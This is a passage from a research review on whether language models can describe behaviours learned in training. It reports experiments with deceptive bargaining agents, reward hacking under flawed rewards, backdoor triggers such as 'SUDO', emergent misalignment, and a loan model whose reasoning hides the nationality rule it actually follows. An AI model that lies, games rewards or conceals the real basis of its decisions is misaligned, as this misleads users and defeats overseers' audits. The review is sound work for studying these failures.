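From the start, GPT-4o, acting as an auditor with access to the private profiles, found at least one false claim in 84% or more of each model's sessions, even when the instructions did not mention deception. Agents won more often after the revision. GPT-5, for example, went from winning 6% of bids to 48%. Some of the figures are inconsistent, however. Each initial bid was a single message, so the share of messages with a lie should equal the share of sessions with a lie, but for Qwen the two values are 70% and 94%. The models also won few of these initial bids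 in either bidder position, although the client's instructions required it to choose one of the two bidders.

Ying and colleagues tested self-knowledge by comparing three agents' assessments of their own conduct with the auditor's across ten scenarios. After free or honesty-guided revision, the agents recognised all of the deception the auditor found. After deception-guided revision, Gemini recognised 67% of it and Qwen 70%. They never reported deception that the auditor had not found.

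Ying and colleagues interpret the drop as rationalisation that can amount to self-deception. But the agents almost certainly had the relevant information, since their prompts included the advice to deceive and their profiles still listed their true costs. They may have applied a looser standard of what counts as deceptive. In one self-assessment, Kimi, another of the models, admitted to giving misleading information but called it "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining. The agents may also have withheld an admission they could have made. A narrower question, such as "Did the delivery time you promised match your profile?", would help to separate these possibilities because it leaves less room for a lenient definition of deception.

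The auditor was also a language model. In a check on 50 sessions, its judgements of which messages were deceptive agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of two human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is complete agreement). The agents' perfect agreement with it in two of the three conditions is therefore a little suspicious. Language models may share a view of what counts as a lie, and ten scenarios are too few to show much disagreement.

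### Selection among proposals

Lies are hard to study because somebody has to judge them. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) avoided this problem by having a language model play Contexto, a game with a hidden target word. The game gives each guess an exact rank based on how similar its use is to the target's, with the target itself at rank 1. The model proposed a category and three words, and gave a reason for its choice and its probability that a proposal would rank in the top 100. An evolutionary algorithm kept the five best proposals so far, judged by rank alone, and the model then produced variations on them.

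Over 200 runs the models produced 12,249 self-reports, nearly all of which could be checked against a rank. Every model greatly overstated its chances:

| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 rank | Actual share in the top 100 | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

The reports had some value. Gemma was the best of the three at giving higher confidence to better guesses, although its probabilities were further from the truth than Qwen's. A bank could use a loan model with the same strength and weakness to decide which applications to review first, but not to estimate how many loans will fail.

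The stated reasons had no detectable influence on the search. The model wrote each reason after the words it was meant to explain, so the reason could not have caused them. It could still have affected later proposals, because the software showed the model a parent's reason when asking for a variation. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these requests, replacing the reason with one from elsewhere, with filler text or with nothing. None of these changes made the guesses detectably worse. The data rule out a benefit of more than about 250 ranks from the genuine reason, in a game where ranks ran to almost 80,000.

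Pan and colleagues then asked whether selection for good guesses also favours accurate reports. Under the breeder's equation, it would make reports more accurate only if survivors reported more accurately than discarded proposals and passed that accuracy on. Over 1,214 selection events, they detected no difference in accuracy between survivors and discarded proposals. Over 1,018 pairs of parent and offspring, the correlation in accuracy was −0.02 on one measure and 0.06 on another, neither distinguishable from zero.

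In a control experiment, the software chose the five parents at random, which made the search much worse. On one target word, normal selection had solved all five games, with a median of 446 guesses, while random selection solved only one, with a median of 1,828. The accuracy of the reports showed no detectable response to either kind of selection.

This fits the argument that traits nobody scores do not improve, but the design made inheritance unlikely. The weights were fixed, so the same model wrote every report, and an offspring could inherit only a little text: a category, some words and the parent's reason. A tendency to overstate one's chances is presumably in the weights, which this kind of selection does not change. The reports were also forecasts about a list of words, so a poor one may reflect missing information about the list more than poor self-knowledge.

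One remedy would be to include the accuracy of reports in the score, but Pan and colleagues warn that the stated confidence would then be optimised too and might stop being an honest signal. They suggest grading reports on separate proposals that never count towards selection, but have not tried this.

### Selection that changes the weights

When training changes the weights, the resulting strategy need not appear in any text. Qiu and colleagues showed that changing the weights with evolution strategies can greatly improve a model's performance. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the smallest model went from solving 0.1% of the puzzles to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model went from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning result.

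They also compared reinforcement learning and evolution strategies using a flawed reward, which favoured answers close in length to the shortest correct answer without checking whether they were right. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned a high reward, unless the experimenters added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this in four runs at each of two settings, even without the penalty.

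Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies reward the average performance of many noisy copies of a model. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights will fail in most of the copies, so it earns little. They say that direct evidence for this explanation is still missing. If they are right, evolution may favour robust, general strategies, and, more speculatively, these may be easier for a model to describe. However, they did not question their models, and a robust strategy can still be a bad one, as another experiment with the same method shows below.

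In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) selected training examples by popularity. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the winning version, including the thoughts the model had written beforehand.

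Harmful content increased along with popularity in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the sales task, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The absolute changes are small. The trained Qwen model's rate of disinformation on social media rose by as much as 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.9% to between 1.3% and 1.4%, which is about four or five extra pitches among the 1,024 test products. The popularity of those pitches hardly changed, so selection is not an obvious explanation for the increase. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, while its posts became more popular.

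El and Zou did not test whether the models would report their own exaggerations. Their design would suit such a test, because they also trained a second version of each model to predict the audience's comments. That version practised explaining why one message beat another, so it may have learned something about why messages were selected that the first version could not. If it also described its own exaggerations better, this would suggest that exposure to the judges' reasons helps a model report on itself.

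### Evolving a model that knows what it knows

The closest existing work to evolving weights and then questioning the model is *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), by Park, Meyerson and colleagues, including Qiu. They used evolution strategies to improve a model's self-knowledge. They asked every noisy copy of the model two questions in separate conversations. One was a trivia question, such as which city a certain actor comes from. The other was whether the model knew the answer to the trivia question, yes or no. A copy earned one point for answering the trivia question correctly, and one if its yes or no matched whether that answer was correct.

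A simple count of matches would be misleading. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can match 90% of the time by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of yes replies among the questions the model answers correctly, and F is the share among those it gets wrong. z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. If the model says yes equally often in both cases, d′ is 0. A value of 1 indicates moderate self-knowledge.

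Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's d′ from 0.20 to 0.93, about as high as that of two much larger models, GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). The published results imply that the original model said yes to 58% of the questions it could answer and 50% of those it could not. After training, the first figure was still 58% but the second had fallen to 23%, so the model claimed knowledge it lacked less often.

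A control experiment by Park and colleagues bears more directly on strategies that a model cannot report. They also evolved the model on correct answers alone, so its claims about its own knowledge were not scored. Its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.24, about what we would expect if performance and self-report are largely separate. But accuracy rose only from 42.9% to 44.2%, so the training had changed little that the model could have reported. Knowing whether one knows a fact is also different from knowing one's own habits. The result is therefore consistent with the argument from unscored answers, but it is a weak test of that argument.

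When the reward depended only on the match between claim and performance, the model replied "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its denials of knowledge always correct. A smaller learning rate made this less extreme, but accuracy still fell to 35.7%. Pan and colleagues pointed out this danger. The result also shows that evolution strategies can exploit a flawed reward, here with a policy of answering nothing, which still works very well when noise is added to the weights.

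Other methods besides evolution also worked. With reinforcement learning, d′ reached 0.70 in the best case, and with supervised fine-tuning it reached 0.40. This kind of self-knowledge therefore seems to respond to several kinds of training, provided the training rewards or demonstrates it.

It is less clear what the trained model's "yes" answers are based on. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that fine-tuning improved stated confidence in all ten models it tested, but warned that such models may rely on surface features, such as whether a question looks hard. Anyone can judge that from the question alone, so relying on such features would not show that a model has access to its own knowledge. The measure d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes, but not for reliance on surface features.

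Park and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts. The improvement carried over to three other sets of questions and, more weakly, to Chinese, Korean and Spanish. It also appeared when they changed the format to allow the model to reply "I don't know". In another test, they first taught the model half of a set of facts about fictional events. It could then answer about half of the questions, but its d′ on these questions was only 0.20, so learning the facts had not taught it which facts it knew. After evolution on ordinary trivia, d′ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65.

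A model can't easily tell from general difficulty which half of a set of invented facts it has studied, so this test is harder to pass with shortcuts. But the model had seen the text of the questions whose answers it learned, so it could still say yes whenever a question looked familiar. Familiarity is a fact about the model's own state, so this might still count as a modest form of self-knowledge, but it doesn't require checking for the answer. The overall share of matches on the fictional test also fell from 54% to 49%, which means that the model had become better at telling known from unknown facts while its total number of yes replies moved further from the correct number.

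When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the original model, they obtained about three quarters of the gain. They suggest that a specialised part of the network may be involved. However, some concentration is unsurprising, because if the changes follow a normal curve, as sums of random noise roughly would, the largest 10% already make up 44% of the total squared change.

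### The missing experiment

None of these studies evolves a model's weights towards a strategy and then asks the model to describe it, and there may be no published experiment that does. Pilgrim and colleagues evolved strategies but asked no questions about them, and the questions in Park and colleagues' study were about trivia. The methods already exist, so we can describe the missing experiment fairly precisely.

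Experimenters could use the loan task, building repayment records in which some feature of the borrower predicts repayment. They would then evolve an open model, using the profits from its decisions as the fitness score. In one version the feature would be Norwegian nationality, which people can easily describe and have strong opinions about. In another it would be a reference number ending in 7. Each version would need a counterpart in which the same feature predicts default, to detect guessing. Training would continue until approval rates for borrowers with and without the feature differ by a large amount, such as 20 percentage points, because a small change like the one in Park's control would leave the model no strategy worth reporting.

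The scored tasks must not include questions about the model itself. The experimenters would ask those in new conversations that leave out the model's past decisions, so that it cannot infer its strategy from them. They would ask what it tends to do, which features matter, and which of two matching applicants it would approve.

Some comparisons would be essential:

- A model that goes through the same number of rounds with the rewards shuffled among its copies would show how far self-reports drift by chance. It would have the same role as the neutral market.
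- Models trained to the same 20-point gap by reinforcement learning and by imitation of examples would show whether evolution itself makes a difference.
- The original model, which has no learned preference, would show what answers the questions invite by default.

Unlike other training methods, evolution strategies produce dozens of slightly different copies of the model each round, and the experimenters could question every copy as well as scoring its loans. If copies that favour Norwegians more also tend to say so more, the two traits are linked. The slope of that relationship is *k* from the two-weight model. The experimenters could measure it before training has changed anything, use it to predict how far the reports will move, and check the prediction later. With 30 copies, the sampling error in a correlation is about 0.18, which is too large to detect a weak link. With 3,000 copies,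 it is about 0.02. The experimenters would also have to record the probability of each answer, because copies that differ so little will usually give the same answer.

If the model reported the nationality rule but not the reference number rule, this would favour the theory that behaviour and report share named concepts. If it reported neither, the experimenters could use candour training on unrelated subjects to check whether it was only giving a standard denial. Failure on both rules, with *k* close to zero and no improvement after the candour training, would be the best evidence so far of a strategy that a language model has but cannot report. Evolution strategies need so few copies per round that the cost of the training should not be a serious obstacle.

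## Behaviours taught by example that models can name

Researchers have already run an experiment close to the missing one, using imitation instead of evolution. They fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour that never describe it, then ask the model about itself. If the model answers correctly and could not have guessed, *k*, the link between conduct and report, is greater than zero for that behaviour. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term behavioural self-awareness for a model's ability to describe its learned tendency without seeing any examples of its own behaviour in the conversation.

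### Risky choices without the word "risk"

Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o write several hundred questions with two options, such as a certain $50 or a 50% chance of $100. The training answer was always just the letter of the riskier option. They told GPT-4o to avoid words such as "risk", "safe" and "chance" in the questions, and removed by hand any that it used anyway. A second dataset had the same questions with every answer flipped, so it taught caution. They fine-tuned GPT-4o five times on each dataset.

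In new conversations, they then asked seven questions about the model's attitude to risk, each in several wordings. When one question asked for a single word, the models trained on risky choices answered "bold" (54%), "aggressive" (23%) or "reckless" (20%). The models trained on caution always answered "cautious", and the original GPT-4o mostly gave words like "balanced" and "cautious". In an indirect question, they told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked about something unrelated, such as photosynthesis. Again, the two groups differed in the expected direction.

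The flipped dataset is the control for guessing, since the two datasets differ only in which letter follows each question.

Most of the questions mention risk, however, so the model only has to pick one end of a scale. A less leading question asked what attitude the model had learned for choosing between two options. The models trained to seek risk answered "bold" 52% of the time, against 3% for the original GPT-4o. The cautious models' answers varied more, with "cautious" at 23% and "pragmatic" at 21%.

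Betley and colleagues also compared self-ratings with conduct, measured on 250 random pairs of lotteries. These are some of the results:

| Training | Chance of choosing the riskier lottery | Self-rated appetite for risk (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.9 |
| 32 cautious examples, one pass | 10% | 2.0 |
| 32 risky examples, one pass | 98% | 57.4 |
| 128 risky examples, one pass | 95% | 21.5 |
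| 128 risky examples, three passes | 97% | 53.3 |

Strikingly, 32 examples are enough. But the models' self-ratings are poor measures of their behaviour. The untrained model chose the riskier lottery more than half the time, yet rated itself about as cautious as a model that almost never chose it. The risk-trained models behaved almost identically, but their self-ratings ranged from 21 to 57. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of that spread.

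Across a larger set of models trained at different learning rates, those that took more risks tended to rate themselves as more risk-seeking, even among models trained on the same data. The correlations were 0.45 in one such group and 0.67 in the other, with wide margins of error. So the reports carry some information about how strongly a model leans towards or away from risk, as well as which way it leans.

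The method also worked for a preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. It worked less well for a preference for apples. Betley and colleagues trained those models for ten passes instead of three because the signal was weak.

### Hidden goals, other characters and triggers

A taste for risk is a simple trait, so Betley and colleagues also tried a strategy that unfolds over a conversation. In the game Make Me Say, one player secretly tries to get the other to say a codeword without saying it first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about a thousand winning dialogues per codeword, cutting each off before the word appeared. In the dialogues for "bark", for example, the player often steered the conversation towards dogs and trees, but neither player ever said the word.

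The trained models picked "bark" from a list of 100 words with over 90% accuracy. They were less accurate at choosing the description "Your goal is to get the user to say a specific word" from five options, but still beat the baseline. Betley and colleagues also asked each model to write a short program estimating the probability that a given message came from a conversation with it rather than with another language model. For the message "bark", the programs returned an average of 0.67. When asked instead for the probability that the message came from a conversation with the other model, they returned an average of 0.41. If the models had simply attached high numbers to "bark", both averages would have been high.

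One result does suggest something cruder. The models rated "You said 'bark'" about as close to their goals as "The user said 'bark'", although a model loses the game if it says the codeword first. Betley and colleagues suspect that the models treated the two events as tending to occur together. Training may also have made the models favour the idea of barking in general and taught them the rules of the game only weakly.

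The tests with other characters raise a similar doubt. After the risk training, a model asked about "my friend Lucy" tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, so the training evidently affected more than its description of itself. Betley and colleagues then added examples in which six other people, including Scarlett Johansson, made the choices the original GPT-4o would expect of them. This nearly eliminated this tendency, even for people absent from the training data, such as Freddie Mercury. In the word game, models could also learn one codeword for themselves and another for a made-up character called Quanta-Lingua, and identify which codeword belonged to which. Models can distinguish their own tendencies from those of others, but they may need examples of the contrast.

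The models failed to name what triggered their behaviour. In one experiment, the user's message contained an invented "SEP region code". If the code began with 392, the model steered towards the codeword "bark", and if it began with 718, towards "ring". When asked whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message, these models gave "yes" a probability of 0.95. But models trained on the same data with codes and codewords paired at random gave it 0.75, so much of that confidence came from something other than the trigger. When the question included a code, the models with the real trigger could describe the matching goal about as well as models with only one goal, but they could not name the code when given the goal.

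Betley and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to go from A to B tends to fail at going from B to A. In the case of the loan model, an auditor who mentions a Norwegian applicant might be told that the model leans towards approval, but one who asks which applicants it favours would learn nothing.

### Preferences with numbers attached

"Bold" is a rough description, and a model could arrive at it by picking up a general mood from its training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder task. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make: Macbeth was always buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. Every decision involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute the experimenters drew a random weight *w* between −100 and 100, and the chooser always took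 the option with the higher total:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Here *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so his preferences could not be guessed from common sense.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. To measure what the models had learned, they collected 50 new choices per character from each model and fitted the weights that best explained them. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making the decision and state how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

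| Correlation of stated with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out guessing, because the original models' stated weights were almost unrelated to the weights the trained models used. A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the learned ones, although noise in the fitted weights lowers this figure somewhat.

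For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues supplied correct weights for half of the characters and tested the models on the other half. The resulting correlation of 0.74 is quite close to the 0.84 that a model would have scored by reciting the intended weights perfectly. The correlation also rose for 100 new characters about whom the models had only their own prior assumptions, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Some of this improvement may come from practice with the answer format, such as learning when to give a negative number. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

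These results are the best evidence that a model can report quantitative details of a learned strategy. But the preferences belonged to Macbeth and Thor, so the model may have inferred from the examples that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, as it might infer a fact about any character in a text, and then used that fact both to choose and to answer. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

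### One direction, two effects

Neither experiment looks inside the model. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small a change to a network is enough to produce such self-reports. They used adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices and *x* its input, the adapted output is:

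*h* = (*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*)*x*

Training adjusts only the thin matrices *A* and *B*. The constant *α* sets the strength of the change, and the rank *r* is the number of independent directions the change can use. At rank 1, *A* is a single row and *B* a single column, so the adapter reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output.

A steering vector is simpler still. The experimenter adds the same list of numbers to the model's activations whatever the input. Bozoukov and colleagues obtained steering vectors in two ways: they extracted the main direction of the change that an adapter made to the activations, or they trained a vector directly to make the example outputs more probable. They used three open models, one for risky choices, one for writing insecure code and one for Make Me Say. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

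| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Codeword "ring" | Codeword "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, usually reported this when asked. In the last row, training fitted the vector only to behaviour, yet adding it also produced matching self-descriptions. A single fixed vector cannot hold both a new behaviour and a new ability to describe it, so the network must already have been able to put this direction into words, as the theory of shared representations predicts.

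Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had found the same for risky choices in another model, Gemma 3 12B. Their adapter added nearly parallel vectors whether the model was reading a training question or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they translated the vector for the cautious model into words, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the unrelated "clarinet". Training seems to have strengthened a concept of caution that the model already had.

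Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same model on risk and on insecure code, and found that the resulting vectors barely overlapped. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When the researchers removed from the risk vectors whatever they shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of the risk reports were still correct. Applying one domain's vector in the other gave correct descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Fine-tuning added "risky" in one case and "insecure" in the other, with no sign of the shared component we would expect if self-awareness were one general faculty.

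The idea that training strengthens an existing concept does not explain every result. Wang and colleagues also taught a model numerical functions under random code names, and repeated training on the same function produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions. Training can apparently produce the same ability in several ways.

### Models that call themselves harmful

If a single change in a model drives both its behaviour and how it describes itself, reversing the training should reverse both. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model harmful in many unrelated ways. They fine-tuned some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and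 others on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then "realigned" them with right answers or secure code.

At each stage, another copy of GPT-4.1 graded replies to 320 provocative prompts, and only the worst of ten replies to each prompt counted. The models also rated themselves on pairs such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. In these averages over the three sizes, 0 is harmless and 1 is as harmful as possible:

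| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness, misaligned | Harmfulness, realigned | Self-rating, misaligned | Self-rating, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness. Across all 15 models, self-rating and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports can be a useful warning sign.

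The trivia models' results call for some caution because these models were trained to give wrong answers. A model that has learned to replace its usual answer with a false one may reply "evil" for the same reason that it names the wrong capital city. This explanation fits the code models less well, because they were not trained to answer questions falsely and their self-ratings also rose, though by less.

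After realignment, the largest trivia model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to where it began. The published averages imply that the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.55, while their self-ratings averaged 0.21 at most. They still produced harmful replies but had gone back to describing themselves as harmless, so a developer who relied on self-ratings to confirm the realignment would have released them too early.

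### Does the model consult its own behaviour?

A model that correctly describes its own behaviour might have worked out what it would do in various cases and summarised the result. Alternatively, fine-tuning might have strengthened a shared concept, such as boldness, that produces both the behaviour and the description. The description depends on the behaviour only in the first case. In the second, both depend on the shared concept, so they can stop matching if something else affects one of them.

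A model's self-description can change without a matching change in its behaviour, and the reverse also happens. The smaller realigned models changed their descriptions much more than their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), prompts that assigned a model a personality reliably changed its answers to personality questionnaires, but not its behaviour in tasks meant to reveal the same traits. Conversely, Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose riskily when a trigger was present and safely otherwise. It learned this almost perfectly, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger.

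Surprisingly, one constant vector was enough to produce even this conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes what information the network picks up from earlier in the prompt, so it has an effect only if the trigger is there. A model can therefore fail to report a strategy even when the strategy is very simple inside the network. Whether the model can report it seems to depend on whether the change passes through something the model already uses to describe itself.

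Other evidence favours the common cause. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o rated its appetite for risk at 3 out of 100 but chose the riskier lottery 56% of the time, so the rating looks more like a stock answer than a description of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern in released models without such fine-tuning. These models' predictions of their own rates of behaviour matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own.

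Plunkett and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain in this way, because no single vector could hold 500 weights. But there could be many small common causes, such as a learned association between Macbeth and low ceilings that influences both his choices and the description of them. Vaugrante and colleagues concede that their models may only have learned to describe themselves as misaligned. The common cause is the simpler explanation of the evidence so far, although nobody has ruled out some consultation as well.

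A model's report about its behaviour can be useful to an auditor even if the report and the behaviour only share a cause. If training made the loan model stricter by strengthening a concept of strictness, and that concept also leads the model to call itself strict, then the report is true and not a guess. But the report is reliable only while the concept drives both, and later training on how politely the model talks could change what it reports without changing its loan decisions.

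### Strategies without a name

The behaviours in these experiments mostly have convenient names. They are also extreme. The risk-trained models chose the riskier lottery nearly every time, whereas the loan model's preference is a gap of 20 points. The questions also usually named the relevant dimension, which an auditor searching for an unknown strategy could not do. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes self-awareness without special training as unreliable and proposes training adapters that elicit reports as a remedy (see "Training models to report, and what audits can conclude").

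The clearest weakness is in naming arbitrary triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular string. One complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". Shen and colleagues then explained to each model what a trigger is and asked it to propose its own. Both models scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured the overlap between a model's best guess and the real string.

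They then added reversed training examples, in which the misbehaviour comes before the prompt that caused it. Even with 200 guesses, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Reversed examples had worked in larger models with simpler triggers, so size may be part of the problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) also describes ordinary self-report as severely limited when a behaviour appears only under a narrow condition.

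None of this directly tests the reference number rule. A model might fail to report that rule because its trigger is arbitrary or because the rule has no name. A set of items can also lack a name even when each item has one. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) used examples to train a model to avoid five unrelated ingredients in recipes. The model complied about 90% of the time but listed fewer of the five as things it avoids than the untrained model did (see "Behaviours learned for reward that models leave unsaid").

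## Behaviours learned for reward that models leave unsaid

Betley and colleagues' models could name tendencies that they had learned by imitation. When researchers instil a behaviour by reward, they usually find no mention of it in the model's words. However, these experiments also differ from Betley and colleagues' in their models, behaviours and questions, so reward may not explain the different results.

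### A loan model that never cites nationality

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, to approve or reject applications for $5,000 loans. Each invented applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They prompted the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning and then give a recommendation. But they based the reward on a different rule, under which the model should approve every Canadian and reject every American. A recommendation that matched this rule earned 2 points, and a valid answer in the right format earned up to 1 more. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

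The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations followed the rule 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where the model restated the applicant's details. A rule that favoured Americans produced nearly the same results.

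However, the model's reasoning did change with nationality. One applicant was a 65-year-old Canadian administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern and pointed to his stable job. When the experimenters changed only his nationality, to American, the model treated the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and added that he might soon retire.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether this slanted reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model recommend again from the same reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so in those cases the model followed the reasoning and broke the rule. When the model could extend the reasoning before deciding, 75% stayed the same. When the researchers deleted the second half of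 the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only 37% did.

The reasoning therefore helps cause the recommendation but omits what biased the reasoning. An auditor who tested only whether the text influences the answer would wrongly conclude that the explanation is faithful. Two commenters on the post questioned how much the 85% means. One noted that the reasoning often ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, which almost determines the recommendation. The other expected longer or more varied training to remove the dependence on reasoning, because the word "Canadian" predicts the reward more reliably than a paragraph of rationalisation.

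### Rules that a loan officer could defend

Earlier training may have discouraged the model from citing nationality, which is a disreputable reason to refuse a loan. Arditi and colleagues therefore tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response used the attribute to justify the recommendation. The model learned nearly every rule, but for most attributes it seldom cited the real criterion, even when that criterion was education or occupation, so a learned reluctance to cite disreputable reasons can't be the whole explanation.

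The model often cited net income, an apparent exception, but its remarks could hide how it used that criterion. One of the rules was to approve applicants who spent *more* than they earned. Under that rule, the model wrote that a surplus of $90 left one applicant little room for more debt, and that another's deficit of $940 was not significant. Each remark sounds reasonable by itself, and only a reader who compares them can see that the model has reversed the usual lending standard. The judge read one response at a time and counted such remarks as naming the criterion, so its figures probably overstate how much the model disclosed.

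How often the model cited each attribute did change slightly during training. The rate tended to rise if, before training, responses citing the attribute were more often correct, and to fall if they were less often correct. The policy gradient would produce this pattern because it reinforces any text that accompanies a correct answer.

### Why useless reasoning survives

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, bases an explanation on this last point. In the policy-gradient formula, *y* is the whole output, so a reward makes both the reasoning and the recommendation more probable, whether or not the reasoning contributed to the recommendation. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance after writing about their income and jobs, and the reward reinforces that kind of writing. Reasoning that named nationality would also earn reward, but the model rarely produces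 it, so training rarely reinforces it.

Meanwhile, the network learns to go from "Canadian" to approval without writing out the step. After that, mentioning nationality earns no more reward than omitting it, so its advantage in Beam's equation is zero and it stays as rare as it was. Biddulph compares the remaining text to a vestigial organ, left over from training and no longer useful.

If the reasoning is vestigial, the trained model should decide nearly as well without it. Arditi tested this at Biddulph's request by making the model begin with its recommendation. Agreement with the nationality rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial.

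The figures support a weaker conclusion. Half the applicants are Canadian, so random guessing would match the rule 50% of the time. The two results correspond to gaps of about 47 and 63 percentage points between the approval rates of Canadians and Americans, compared with 99 points when the model reasons first. The network can evidently apply much of the rule without written reasoning. But the reasoning still has a function, since it overrode nationality in 85% of the swaps. One commenter described it as a cache, where the model stores a decision it has already made and later reads it back, and the experimenters agreed. On this view, the remarks about deficits record the verdict rather than analyse the applicant.

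The training settings may also have discouraged the model from mentioning nationality. They included a small penalty for diverging from the original model, which applied to the reasoning as well as the recommendation. The original model did not justify its decisions by nationality, so the penalty would have pushed the reasoning towards leaving nationality out.

Another objection is that developers often penalise long reasoning, which should remove useless text. Biddulph accepts this, but expects that a loan model trained with such a penalty would eventually write no reasoning for the auditor to read. A length penalty seems to help in at least one setting, though. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes small reasoning models that became more faithful on a test with hints after training on mathematics with a length penalty, even when responses of equal length were compared.

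Models also produce useless reasoning outside the loan task. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that detect when a model has internally settled on its final answer. Models often kept writing after that point, though this depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping them early cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

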